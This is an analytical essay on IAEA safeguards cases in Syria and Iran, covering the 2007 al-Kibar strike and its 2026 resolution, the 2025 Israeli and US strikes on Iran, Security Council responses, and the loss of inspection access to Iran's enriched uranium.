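The strike caused part of that loss of evidence. An intact reactor would have been very hard to explain away, since the inspectors estimated that its core had 843 channels for fuel. But Syria also carried off the debris and shut the inspectors out. It mattered at least as much that Washington and Jerusalem had withheld their intelligence. If the Agency had received it in July 2007, Syria would have had to show inspectors a nearly finished reactor or refuse them access to it.

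Olmert could have answered that the Board would never have moved in time. The Board took three years after the 2008 inspection to reach a finding. That delay makes his impatience easier to understand, though it is not a fair guide to what the Board would have done with an intact building and fresh intelligence.

The loss of evidence also had political consequences, because a sample from inside the reactor hall would have left much less to dispute. Jodi Lieberman (2011), an arms control specialist, wrote that the Agency had relied so heavily on intelligence from governments that some non-aligned countries called the process secretive and opaque. She thought its "mushy conclusion" damaged the authority of safeguards.

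### The referral and the Council's silence

On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in noncompliance and referred it to the Security Council in the same resolution, whereas a long gap had separated the two steps for Iran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) based the finding on Syria's building of an undeclared reactor and its failure to supply the required design information. The Board noted an "absence of confidence" that the program was exclusively peaceful but did not find that Syria had been making a weapon.

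The United States had proposed the resolution, which passed by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, according to Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims*. Russia, China, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela voted against it. Brazil, India and South Africa were among the abstainers, and Mongolia was absent. Fewer than half of the Board's members supported the resolution. That was enough for a referral, but the referral carried little political weight. The preamble also noted the Agency's regret about the late information and the early use of force, so the United States had sponsored a text that mildly criticized its own conduct.

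The UN Secretary-General sent the resolution and the Agency's report to the Council on 16 June. Council members discussed the matter in private that July but passed no resolution on the reactor, imposed no sanctions over it and did not order Syria to let the inspectors back in. Neither Russia nor China had to use its veto, but both had voted against the Board's resolution in Vienna, and as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* pointed out, either could block the Council. Lieberman called the Board's resolution "an empty victory" for that reason.

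The strike may have made it easier for the Council not to act. By 2011 the reactor had been in ruins for almost four years, so the Council had no construction or start-up to prevent and could only have demanded records and access. In 2006, by contrast, Iran was building up an enrichment program, and Russia and China let the Council order it to stop. An active project gives reluctant members a reason to agree on something, if only to prevent a war.

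The Council's failure to act on the referral may, however, have had little to do with al-Kibar. When the referral reached New York, Assad's forces were killing protesters, and Russia and China were resisting Council measures against his government. They vetoed a resolution on the crackdown that October, and might have protected him even over a working reactor. Rice's plan would have tested the Council at a better time, the summer of 2007, when Syria was at peace and the reactor was still standing.

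The bombing destroyed the reactor but not the fuel made for it, which stayed hidden for fifteen years after the referral. The demand for access to Syria's other sites was therefore more urgent than the Council knew.

### Whether the civil war vindicates the strike

Syria later fell into civil war, and the area around al-Kibar became the heartland of the Islamic State, as Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel’s 2007 Bombing* (2018) notes. Defenders of the raid argue that without it, jihadists might have captured a reactor that would by then have been making plutonium for several years, or Assad, whose forces used chemical weapons in the war, might have kept the plutonium. The Jewish Chronicle credited Israel with denying him a nuclear option.

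This is a stronger case than the one for Osirak. Syria was building in secret, and its reactor was the efficient gas-graphite type that France had refused to sell Iraq. Syria also does not seem to have started again elsewhere, as Iraq did. Its remaining nuclear sites were mostly inactive, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Syria had relied on North Korea's design and help, and within four years Assad was fighting to stay in power, so he had less to rebuild with than Saddam Hussein.

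It is less clear that the raid prevented a Syrian bomb. Syria would still have had to run the reactor, separate the plutonium and build a weapon, and there is little evidence for the last step. *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026) quotes Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, as saying there was "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria. He thought the plutonium might have been meant for North Korea, perhaps for sale to someone else. That possibility would not have reassured Israel much, and spent fuel in a war zone would have been dangerous regardless of who the plutonium was for.

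The main weakness of the civil war argument is that it compares the strike with doing nothing. Nobody in the Bush administration wanted to leave Syria with a working reactor. The question was whether to expose the site first and keep the option of bombing it. The war does not settle that question, since inspectors or a frightened Assad might also have stopped the reactor before 2011. The raid looked wise later because of a war that nobody had planned for, as the Osirak strike did after the Gulf War.

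### What inspectors found after Assad

Access began to improve while Assad was still in power. Grossi met him in Damascus in March 2024, and the Agency took samples at the three related sites that year. The samples contained processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. When Grossi visited in June 2025, the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, granted the Agency "immediate and unrestricted access" to relevant sites (IAEA, 2025).

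The largest discovery came from "Site 99", a place Israel had been watching. Soon after Assad fell, Israeli forces bombed its entrances to block access to the nuclear material inside. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel later threatened to bomb the site again if the material stayed there or if Syria tried to reach it. In the summer of 2026, Israeli monitors saw movement nearby and suspected that Syria was trying to reach the material. The United States asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA. Syrian officials said they had not known the material was there.

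On 17 July Syria wrote to the Agency to disclose an undeclared site outside Damascus, which appears to be Site 99, and invited inspectors in. Grossi said they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). US officials had told Axios that Site 99 held yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, but the inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods. The metal cannot be used directly in a weapon, but a reactor could have turned some of it into plutonium.

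Meanwhile, Syrian crews were digging up al-Kibar. The table compares what the Agency could say in 2011 with its findings in 2026, as reported in *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Associated Press, 2026) and *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026).

| Question | May 2011 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What was the bombed building? | "Very likely" a reactor | A gas-cooled graphite reactor under construction |
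| How would Syria have cooled it? | Inferred from pumps and satellite images | Excavated cooling equipment fits a reactor |
| Where was the fuel? | Unknown; inspectors had only particles | 55 tonnes of fuel rods, made in Syria |
| What were the three related sites for? | No assessment possible | One for uranium processing or fuel-making, two for storing construction material, one of them also for planned reprocessing |

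The Agency's 2011 judgment was right, and Assad's denials were false. Grossi said on 7 September 2026 that the reactor had been "almost completed" and was well suited to making weapons material, though he cautioned that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that he also thought it very possible that Syria had set off its own explosions at the site to frustrate investigators. If so, the bombing left more evidence for inspectors to find than the 2011 report could show.

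Two days later the Board ended the 2011 finding by consensus, on the same day it referred Iran to the Council. *Syria* (Farrey, 2026) reports that the British delegate presented the outcome as proof that the system can resolve even very old cases when states cooperate. That is true, but neither the strike nor the referral got Syria to cooperate, which it did only after Assad lost a war.

The handling of Site 99 offers some support for threatening force without using it. Israel threatened force, the United States restrained it, and inspectors installed cameras to monitor the uranium without another raid. It is hard to tell how much the threat contributed. A US official said that Israel was never on the verge of bombing, and Syria's new government already had good reasons to cooperate because it was trying to repair the country's standing abroad. Cooperation was also easier because the secret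 it was revealing belonged to another regime.

US officials expected the uranium to leave Syria by the end of 2026, while Syria has said it will stay in the country under inspection. Britain wants to know where the material came from. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, says the full extent of the reactor project, the plans for separating plutonium and North Korea's role are still unclear. Grossi said he had no instructions to investigate the North Korean connection further.

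## Iran, June 2025: from a noncompliance finding to air strikes in a day

Unlike in Syria, where the noncompliance finding came almost four years after the bombing, the IAEA Board ruled against Iran before the attack, on Thursday 12 June 2025. Israel began its attack at about 3:15 the next morning, Iranian time. One of its first targets was the enrichment complex at Natanz, where inspectors had been working two days earlier.

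### What the Board decided

France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the resolution. Nineteen members voted for it, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote, according to *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public.

The finding mostly concerned past activities. The IAEA had concluded that Iran never declared nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and that all three had belonged to a secret, organized program that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, then removed it, and inspectors never learned where it went. Some uranium from metal-making experiments in the late 1990s was also missing. The Board complained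 that Iran had "sanitized" sites before inspectors could sample them and had given no technically credible explanation for the uranium particles that inspectors still found.

The Board concluded from this that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared sites amounted to noncompliance, and that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program (Kayhan Life, *Checking Iran's enriched uranium stock is long overdue, IAEA report says*). The Board cited Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium in the preamble as a serious concern but did not base the finding on it. Israel and the United States, however, were mainly worried about the enrichment.

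The Board told Iran to correct its noncompliance urgently but did not yet refer the case to the Security Council. Diplomats told Reuters that referral would take a second resolution, as it had in 2006, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. A senior Western diplomat told the Associated Press that if Iran still refused to cooperate, the Board would probably hold a special session that summer to refer it. The Europeans had also repeatedly threatened to restore the old UN sanctions, which any remaining party to the 2015 nuclear deal could do until October by lodging a complaint. The resolution endorsed the talks then under way between Iran and the United States, and its sponsors planned to keep pressing Iran through the summer.

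Iran answered within hours by promising more enrichment. Behrouz Kamalvandi, a spokesman for its atomic energy organization, announced a third "secure site" and more advanced centrifuges at Fordow, a plant deep under a mountain. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes letters in which Iran told the Agency that the new plant would be at Isfahan and that its design documents were ready to be examined there. The Agency replied the same day that it would send inspectors on 13 June, but it cancelled the visit when the bombing began.

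Iran's promise of more enrichment strengthened the case of those who thought diplomacy useless. But Iran had also declared the plant and offered to show its design, and the Board had just criticized Iran for withholding such information about other new facilities. An inspection on 13 June would at least have shown whether the offer was serious.

American and Iranian negotiators were to meet in Oman that Sunday, 15 June. Washington had proposed that Iran give up enriching uranium on its own soil and join a regional consortium that would enrich it under American and IAEA monitoring. Iran seemed ready to reject the proposal, according to *Iran* (2025), a briefing by Security Council Report, a research organization that follows the UN Security Council.

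### Twelve days of strikes

Israel's opening wave involved more than 200 aircraft, which dropped over 330 munitions on about 100 targets. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, gave the Security Council these Israeli military figures that afternoon (UN Security Council, *9936th meeting*, 2025). The targets included missile factories and air defenses as well as nuclear sites. Israel also killed several of Iran's most senior commanders and some of its nuclear scientists.

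Israel first struck Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment site. The bombs destroyed the above-ground pilot plant, where Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent, and the site's main and backup power supplies. Grossi initially saw no sign of a hit on the underground halls, but he warned that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges there. A few days later, the Agency reported, based on satellite images, that the underground halls had also been hit directly. At Isfahan, Israel struck buildings used to convert uranium and make fuel. It also attacked Fordow, with no reported effect.

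Fordow was the main reason Israel wanted American help. Only the United States had the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-pound bomb designed to reach deeply buried targets. Early on 22 June in Iran (the evening of 21 June in Washington), American forces dropped 12 of these bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan.

| Site | Israel, from 13 June | United States, 22 June | What the IAEA reported by September |
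|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Pilot plant, power supply, then underground halls | Two penetrator bombs | Above-ground pilot plant destroyed; underground halls extensively damaged |
| Fordow | Attacked, with no reported damage | Twelve penetrator bombs | Very significant damage expected |
| Isfahan | Conversion and fuel-making buildings | Cruise missiles | Conversion plant and other fuel facilities damaged |

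Israel also bombed centrifuge workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan, and an unfinished heavy-water reactor that could have produced plutonium for a weapon. The Agency found no sign of an attack on the Tehran Research Reactor, which was in use. Radiation outside the three main sites stayed normal, but the bombing caused contamination inside Natanz.

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel throughout the war, and on 23 June it also fired on an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed the next day. By then the war had killed at least 606 people in Iran, according to its health ministry, and 28 in Israel, according to Israeli authorities.

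### Four Council meetings and no resolution

The Security Council met on Iran four times that June. Iran requested the first three, which were emergency meetings on 13, 20 and 22 June. The fourth, on 24 June, was a regular briefing on the resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal.

At the first meeting, Israel's ambassador, Danny Danon, said that when Iran advanced its nuclear capabilities, "the Council said nothing". He said he had come "not for permission, but for recognition". Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, also blamed the Council, arguing that if it had enforced its 1981 resolution on Osirak, Israel would not have dared to repeat such an attack. The American delegate said that the United States had known about the attack in advance but had taken no military part in it, according to the UN's *Meeting in Wake of Israeli Air Strikes on Iran*.

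At the third meeting, on the afternoon after the American strikes, China, Pakistan and Russia announced a draft resolution. The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Meets on Iran* (2025) reported that they asked the other members for comments by the following evening. According to Security Council Report, the draft condemned the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities and called for an immediate and unconditional ceasefire. Pakistan's ambassador said in Dawn's *Pakistan outlines contents of UNSC draft resolution* that it also demanded protection for civilians and supported a diplomatic solution "acceptable to all parties". Iravani went further and asked the Council to use Chapter VII against both attackers, according to the UN's summary of the meeting.

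The ceasefire made the draft out of date. On 24 June Russia offered an updated version, which would have the Secretary-General report to the Council on whether the ceasefire was holding. Security Council Report's *July 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), which lists the Council's business for June, mentions no vote on either version.

In 1981, the United States joined the Security Council's unanimous condemnation of the Osirak raid, but in 2025 it was one of the attackers, so any text condemning the strikes needed its consent. Some members who accepted the Board's finding still objected to the bombing. Slovenia's ambassador said at the UN Security Council's *9944th meeting* (2025) that his country had "zero tolerance" for nuclear proliferation and also for attacks on nuclear infrastructure.

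### How much the strikes destroyed

President Donald Trump announced on the night of the American attack that it had "completely and totally obliterated" the three sites, before anyone could have known whether it had. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, was more careful the next day, and Grossi told the Council that no one could yet assess the underground damage at Fordow. Over the next ten days, officials published or leaked estimates of the delay to Iran's program that ranged from a few months to many years.

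| Date (2025) | Source | Damage | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | Trump | Sites "completely and totally obliterated" | None given |
| 22 June | Caine | "Extremely severe damage and destruction"; final assessment to follow | None given |
| 24 June | US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked early assessment | Core of the program survived | A few months |
| 25 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Fordow unusable | Many years |
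| 25 June | CIA director John Ratcliffe | Several key facilities destroyed | Years to rebuild them |
| 28 June | Grossi, in a television interview | Severe but not total | Some enrichment possible within months |
| 2 July | Pentagon spokesman | Program degraded | One to two years |
| November | IAEA | One of three enrichment plants destroyed, the others at least badly damaged | None given |

The delay estimates conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Grossi estimated how soon Iran could restart a few groups of centrifuges, and Ratcliffe how long it would take to rebuild major plants. Iran could need years to replace what it lost and still be able to enrich some uranium much sooner. Governments that had just ordered an attack also wanted it to look decisive, which gave them a reason to estimate a long delay, while the Defense Intelligence Agency's analysts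 were working within days of the strikes, with little evidence from the ground.

Caine's description of the physical damage, "extremely severe", has held up best. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025), the source of the November entry in the table, supports it more than "obliterated". That assessment relied largely on satellite images because inspectors had not entered any of the seven bombed facilities. American officials had also started to describe the result more modestly by 24 June, when the US representative, Dorothy Shea, told the Council that the operation had met a "narrow objective to degrade Iran's capacity to produce a nuclear weapon".

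None of the delay estimates has had a fair test, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran again eight months later, before the longer estimated delays could have elapsed. The American delegate told the Council that the aim was to ensure Iran "never ever can threaten the world with a nuclear weapon", according to the UN's *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. That aim is hard to reconcile with the idea that the program no longer existed, although a government might also attack to prevent rebuilding.

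Every estimate also involved a guess about how many centrifuges Iran still had. Before the war it had more than 20,000 installed in its three declared plants, and the bombing probably wrecked many of them. But Iran had stopped letting inspectors monitor centrifuge production in February 2021 and had removed their cameras in 2022. The IAEA no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made, so nobody outside the country knew how many it might have in storage.

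### What happened to the uranium

Uranium in steel containers is easier to move or protect from bombs than a centrifuge hall. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the attack began. Most of it was at low enrichment, but the important part was the 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, which the IAEA had last verified only a few days earlier.

That quantity contains about 265 kilograms of U-235, enough for ten bombs at the Agency's threshold of 25 kilograms each if Iran enriches it further. Most of the enrichment work is already done, because separating the isotopes takes the most effort at the start, when nearly all the uranium is U-238. A small fraction of the centrifuges that Iran had before the war could do the rest.

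Iran stored most of its highly enriched uranium at Isfahan. On 22 June Grossi reported apparent hits on the entrances to tunnels used to store enriched material there, but these may not have destroyed anything inside. Iran may also have moved some of the stock. On the first day of the war its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". According to the IAEA, Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. By September the IAEA could no longer measure the stock as accurately as before or say where it was.

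The strikes made Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium harder to use in a weapon. Iran held it as uranium hexafluoride, which can be fed into centrifuges as a gas, but the core of a bomb is normally metal. The attacks damaged the uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, including the area for producing metal, and Iran would have to restore that capacity before it could turn the surviving stock into weapons. This is a better argument for the strikes than the number of buildings destroyed. However, Iran could restore the capacity in a small undeclared workshop, and once inspectors had lost access, other governments would have to find the workshop through their own intelligence.

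As far as anyone can tell, the attackers did much more damage to Iran's declared industry than to its most valuable material. Inspectors also knew the declared industry better than any other part of the program. They had been inside Fordow on 10 June and the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June, but had never seen the site of the new plant at Isfahan.

### When Israel and the United States decided to attack

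Because the attack followed the finding so closely, people have drawn opposite conclusions about how the two were connected. Some think the finding gave the attackers grounds, or at least encouragement. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council on 13 June that Western pressure in Vienna had given Israel "the illusion of permissiveness". Israel cited the finding in its letter to the Council, and Shea cited it on 24 June just before she defended the American strikes. Others think Israel had decided to attack long before the finding, and that its attack cut off the procedure the finding had opened.

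The evidence on timing supports the second view. A week into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had given the order to eliminate Iran's nuclear program in November 2024. He had planned the strike for late April and then put it off for operational reasons, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu*. Other accounts fit this:

- **October 2024.** Israel bombed Iran's air defenses, which made a larger attack look feasible.
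- **Late November 2024.** Military intelligence and the air force held a ten-hour conference on how to strike Iran as soon as possible, and intelligence set up an office of about 120 people to work on it, according to The Jerusalem Post.
- **December 2024.** Israel's leaders were debating only when to strike, according to Israel Hayom's *The untold story of the Iran war* (2025).
- **March 2025.** Senior officials had decided to strike by June at the latest, with or without the United States, because Iran would have rebuilt its air defenses by the second half of the year. The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* attributes this to two people with knowledge of the matter.

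Much of this comes from officials who were proud of the campaign and may have made the decision sound firmer than it was. Israel could also still have cancelled the order; it had already postponed the operation in April. But Netanyahu's account is more believable because it is awkward for Israel's own case. Israel told the Council that it had acted as a last resort because diplomacy had failed. Netanyahu said he had ordered the operation months before the American talks with Iran began that spring, and that operational problems, not diplomacy, had delayed it.

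The finding could still have affected the choice of day, or made it easier for other governments to excuse the attack. In a speech on 13 June, France's ambassador cited the finding and reaffirmed Israel's right to protect itself. No public evidence supports Russia's implication that the four sponsors timed their resolution to prepare the way for a war. The resolution expressed support for the talks, and the Europeans kept calling for negotiations after the bombing started. The American position is harder to interpret, because Washington sponsored the resolution and also knew of Israel's plans before the attack.

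The United States seems to have decided to bomb Iran only after the war had begun. Bob, in *Israel's target bank in Iran expanded after US showed interest*, reports that Trump told Netanyahu on 18 June that he had already decided to attack. Freiberg (2025), in *Trump finalized Iran attack plan last Wednesday*, cites an unsourced Israeli television report that gives the same date. On 19 June the White House read out a statement from Trump saying he would decide "within the next two weeks". If the reports are right, he had by then given up on the diplomacy he was still offering. Israel's apparent success in the air is a likelier reason for his change of mind than the noncompliance finding, which was already a week old.

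The attack cut the procedure short. Iran had less than a day to respond to the Board, and it called off the talks in Oman. Diplomats had expected a special session that summer to refer Iran to the Council, but it did not take place.

The procedure might not have achieved anything. The Board had passed five resolutions since 2020 calling on Iran to cooperate, with little result, so Israel had reason to doubt that a sixth would work. But the sixth was the first of the six to find Iran in noncompliance, and the Europeans could restore UN sanctions without risking a Russian or Chinese veto. Iran had never faced both pressures at once while its plants were still intact and inspectors were inside them.

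## Iran after the strikes: what happened to inspection

IAEA inspectors have not entered any of Iran's bombed sites since June 2025. Rauf (2025) writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the Agency used to carry out hundreds of inspections in the country every year, with regular access to the enrichment plants. Some supporters of military threats argue that fear of an attack makes a suspect government admit inspectors. Iran is a good test of this argument because the IAEA records which sites its inspectors enter and when.

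### Access before the second war

The Agency stopped its work in Iran when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation. Iranian officials played this down, saying the law only let the Supreme National Security Council decide on each request. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He asked for a special report on the enriched uranium and offered to discuss how inspectors could safely enter the damaged plants.

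Inspectors first returned in late August, to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. According to Rauf, who once headed verification policy at the Agency, Russia insisted on that visit because its nuclear agreement with Iran required it. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo to resume inspections more widely. The text is not public. In World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, Grossi said the arrangement covered every nuclear facility in Iran and provided for reports on the bombed ones and the material inside them. It set no deadline for those reports.

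On 28 September the UN sanctions suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force at the request of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which accused Iran of violating the deal. Iran announced that it would suspend the Cairo arrangement in response, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Inspectors still carried out ten inspections at seven undamaged facilities that October and November. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the arrangement terminated the same day. It still let inspectors into five more undamaged facilities by mid-February.

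The table is based mainly on the Agency's reports of February and June 2026. Like the Agency, it counts Bushehr's three reactor units, two of them unfinished, as separate facilities.

| Period | Access to the 13 facilities undamaged in June 2025 | Access to bombed facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June to late August 2025 | None | None |
| Late August to mid-November 2025 | Seven | None |
| Mid-November 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Five more, leaving only an unfinished power plant | None |
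| 28 February to 31 May 2026 | None | None |
| June to August 2026 | Bushehr only, 1–3 June | None |
| September to mid-November 2026 | Bushehr only, 12–15 September | None |

AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes Bushehr as the only facility inspected "since last June". This is true if "last June" means June 2026, but not if it means June 2025.

The third row gives some support to the case for threats. Iran opened more sites that winter even as it complained of threats, so the threats did not stop it from cooperating and may have encouraged it. But those sites mattered much less than the enrichment plants and the stores of highly enriched uranium, where the threats gained the inspectors nothing. On 2 February 2026 Iran wrote to the Agency that continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and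 that removing the threats would allow further cooperation. Grossi answered the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on their removal.

Grossi also attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. The IAEA expected technical discussions to follow in Vienna in the week beginning 2 March. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its inspections again. In June 2025, Israel had also attacked two days before a scheduled round of talks.

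This second interruption is a better test than the first, because access had been growing in the months before it. By late February, inspectors had visited twelve of the thirteen undamaged facilities. Over the next nine months, they entered only Bushehr.

### Nuclear sites in the war of 2026

President Trump has said that one of the main reasons for the war was to keep Iran from being able to develop nuclear weapons, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). He has also continued to insist that the June 2025 strikes "obliterated" the program.

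The attacks seem to have done less damage to the enrichment plants than those of 2025, and Reuters reported in November that there had been no "major" strikes on nuclear sites since then. The plants were already in ruins or badly damaged. But the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists several places that were hit:

- **Natanz.** Satellite images from early March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant. Iran reported further attacks on the site on 12 and 21 March.
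- **Khondab.** A plant that produced heavy water, which some reactors need, suffered severe damage in late March.
- **Bushehr.** Iran reported attacks on the site on four dates in March and April. One damaged a structure about 350 meters from the reactor.

Bushehr was the most dangerous of these targets because its reactor, unlike Osirak in 1981, had already operated. The war also endangered a reactor at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, which was not one of the attackers. Grossi told the Board that a drone damaged electrical equipment at the plant on 17 May, and that the plant then needed backup diesel generators.

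In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, which Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) describes as a set of broad agreements in principle. Grossi announced that inspections would go ahead. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports Tehran's answer that they would have to wait for a final deal. A senior Iranian diplomat said Iran would settle the question of the bombed sites only as part of such a deal, and only after the other side had acted to end all sanctions, according to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026).

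The memorandum did not last. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) accused the United States of violating it after three weeks and of again bombing "peaceful safeguarded nuclear facilities", which he did not name. One strike in July reportedly hit Darkhovin, where Iran was in the early stages of building a power reactor. The site had contained no nuclear material in February, so inspectors had not needed to visit it. If the report is correct, the strike hit a safeguarded site but did not affect the uranium that worried the Board.

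By November Iran was refusing to discuss the return of inspectors. It told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not resume amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president against its nuclear facilities, but said it was firmly committed to resuming full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed.

### Why the uranium is hard to account for

Inspectors measure uranium once, attach tags and seals, and then use cameras and the plant's records to track it, rather than measuring every container on every visit. If any of these safeguards fails, they lose continuity of knowledge: they know what a store contained at the last check, but not what has happened to the material since.

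The Agency aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. By November 2026 it had not been able to check Iran's stock for about seventeen months.

The Agency does have a good starting point. Of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the Agency estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. Rauf writes that it also has an accurate count of the tagged storage cylinders from just before the war. If Iran presented all of those cylinders intact, inspectors could weigh them, sample the contents and compare the results with their records. That would close most of the gap for this part of the stock.

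But the cylinders are small, about a meter long and 12 centimeters across, and Rauf estimates that 16 or more could hold the whole 60 percent stock. If 16 cylinders held equal amounts, each would contain roughly 16.5 kilograms of U-235. Any two would be easy to hide and would together contain more than the Agency's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that 60 percent uranium can technically be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

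The harder problem is uranium that the bombing may have destroyed or scattered. Some of it may have leaked from broken containers, contaminated the wreckage or drifted away as fine particles. Inspectors would have to estimate the loss by sifting through concrete, steel and damaged records amid unexploded bombs and toxic chemicals. About 42 kilograms of 60 percent uranium contain a significant quantity of U-235, roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors would have to account for more than nine-tenths of the stock to rule out that this much was missing. A government could hide 42 kilograms and claim the bombing had destroyed it, and might be unable to prove that claim even if it were true. Rauf expects doubts about the completeness of Iran's declarations to persist, though he points out that the Agency has coped with difficult conditions before.

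The uranium may also have moved. In February 2026 the Agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of it, and asked to inspect the stock. Iran refused. Al-Monitor reported in September that the Agency believes more than 200 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium remains at one site. Even if that is right, as much as 240 kilograms could be somewhere else or destroyed.

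Some of the gaps in knowledge about Iran's program predate the strikes. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) notes that the Agency admitted losing continuity of knowledge in May 2025, the month before the attack. Its inspectors had been shut out of Iran's centrifuge workshops since 2021. That gap may be harder to close than the one over the uranium, because inspectors can weigh uranium again but would have to reconstruct the number of centrifuges Iran has built from records and parts under Iranian control. Najafi blamed the Agency's loss of knowledge entirely on "the unlawful war", but the war can explain at most the loss of knowledge about the uranium.

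Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began, so inspectors have no earlier knowledge of it to recover. In February 2026 Iran said that this site had also been attacked. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* concludes that Iran meant to put the plant inside the Isfahan tunnel complex. As of November the Agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, and expressed "increasing concern" about it.

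Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the Agency had not identified any work to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. This supports the strikes more strongly than the early damage estimates did, because it covers sixteen months, but it is little evidence of what Iran is doing elsewhere. The Institute for Science and International Security considers Pickaxe Mountain, another tunnel complex, a possible site for rebuilding the centrifuge program. Satellites can show digging and traffic there, but not what Iran is installing underground.

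Chatham House warns that without inspectors, diplomacy has to rely on each government's own intelligence, so negotiators lack agreed facts. Under any future deal to limit Iran's uranium stock, nobody could verify a reduction without knowing how much there was to begin with. The lack of inspection also affects decisions to attack, because a government that cannot find the uranium may be less willing to bomb, or may assume the worst and bomb more widely.

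### Obstruction or the result of bombing

France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States blame Iran for the disruption to inspections. Their joint statement, published as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), accepts that safety concerns have affected inspections but cites the IAEA's repeated advice that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevents access to the damaged plants. The four governments argue that safeguards are a legal duty that Iran cannot suspend or negotiate over. In November they accused Iran of a "stonewalling strategy", according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

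Some of Iran's refusals are hard to explain by danger to inspectors. In February 2026 the Agency offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran instead of at the site. Iran could also have sent a written report on the uranium. Its safeguards agreement requires one "without delay" after an incident that may have caused a loss of nuclear material, and the Cairo arrangement had included such a report. In June the Iranian diplomat quoted by Xinhua made the end of all sanctions a condition, though ending them would not make a ruined building safer.

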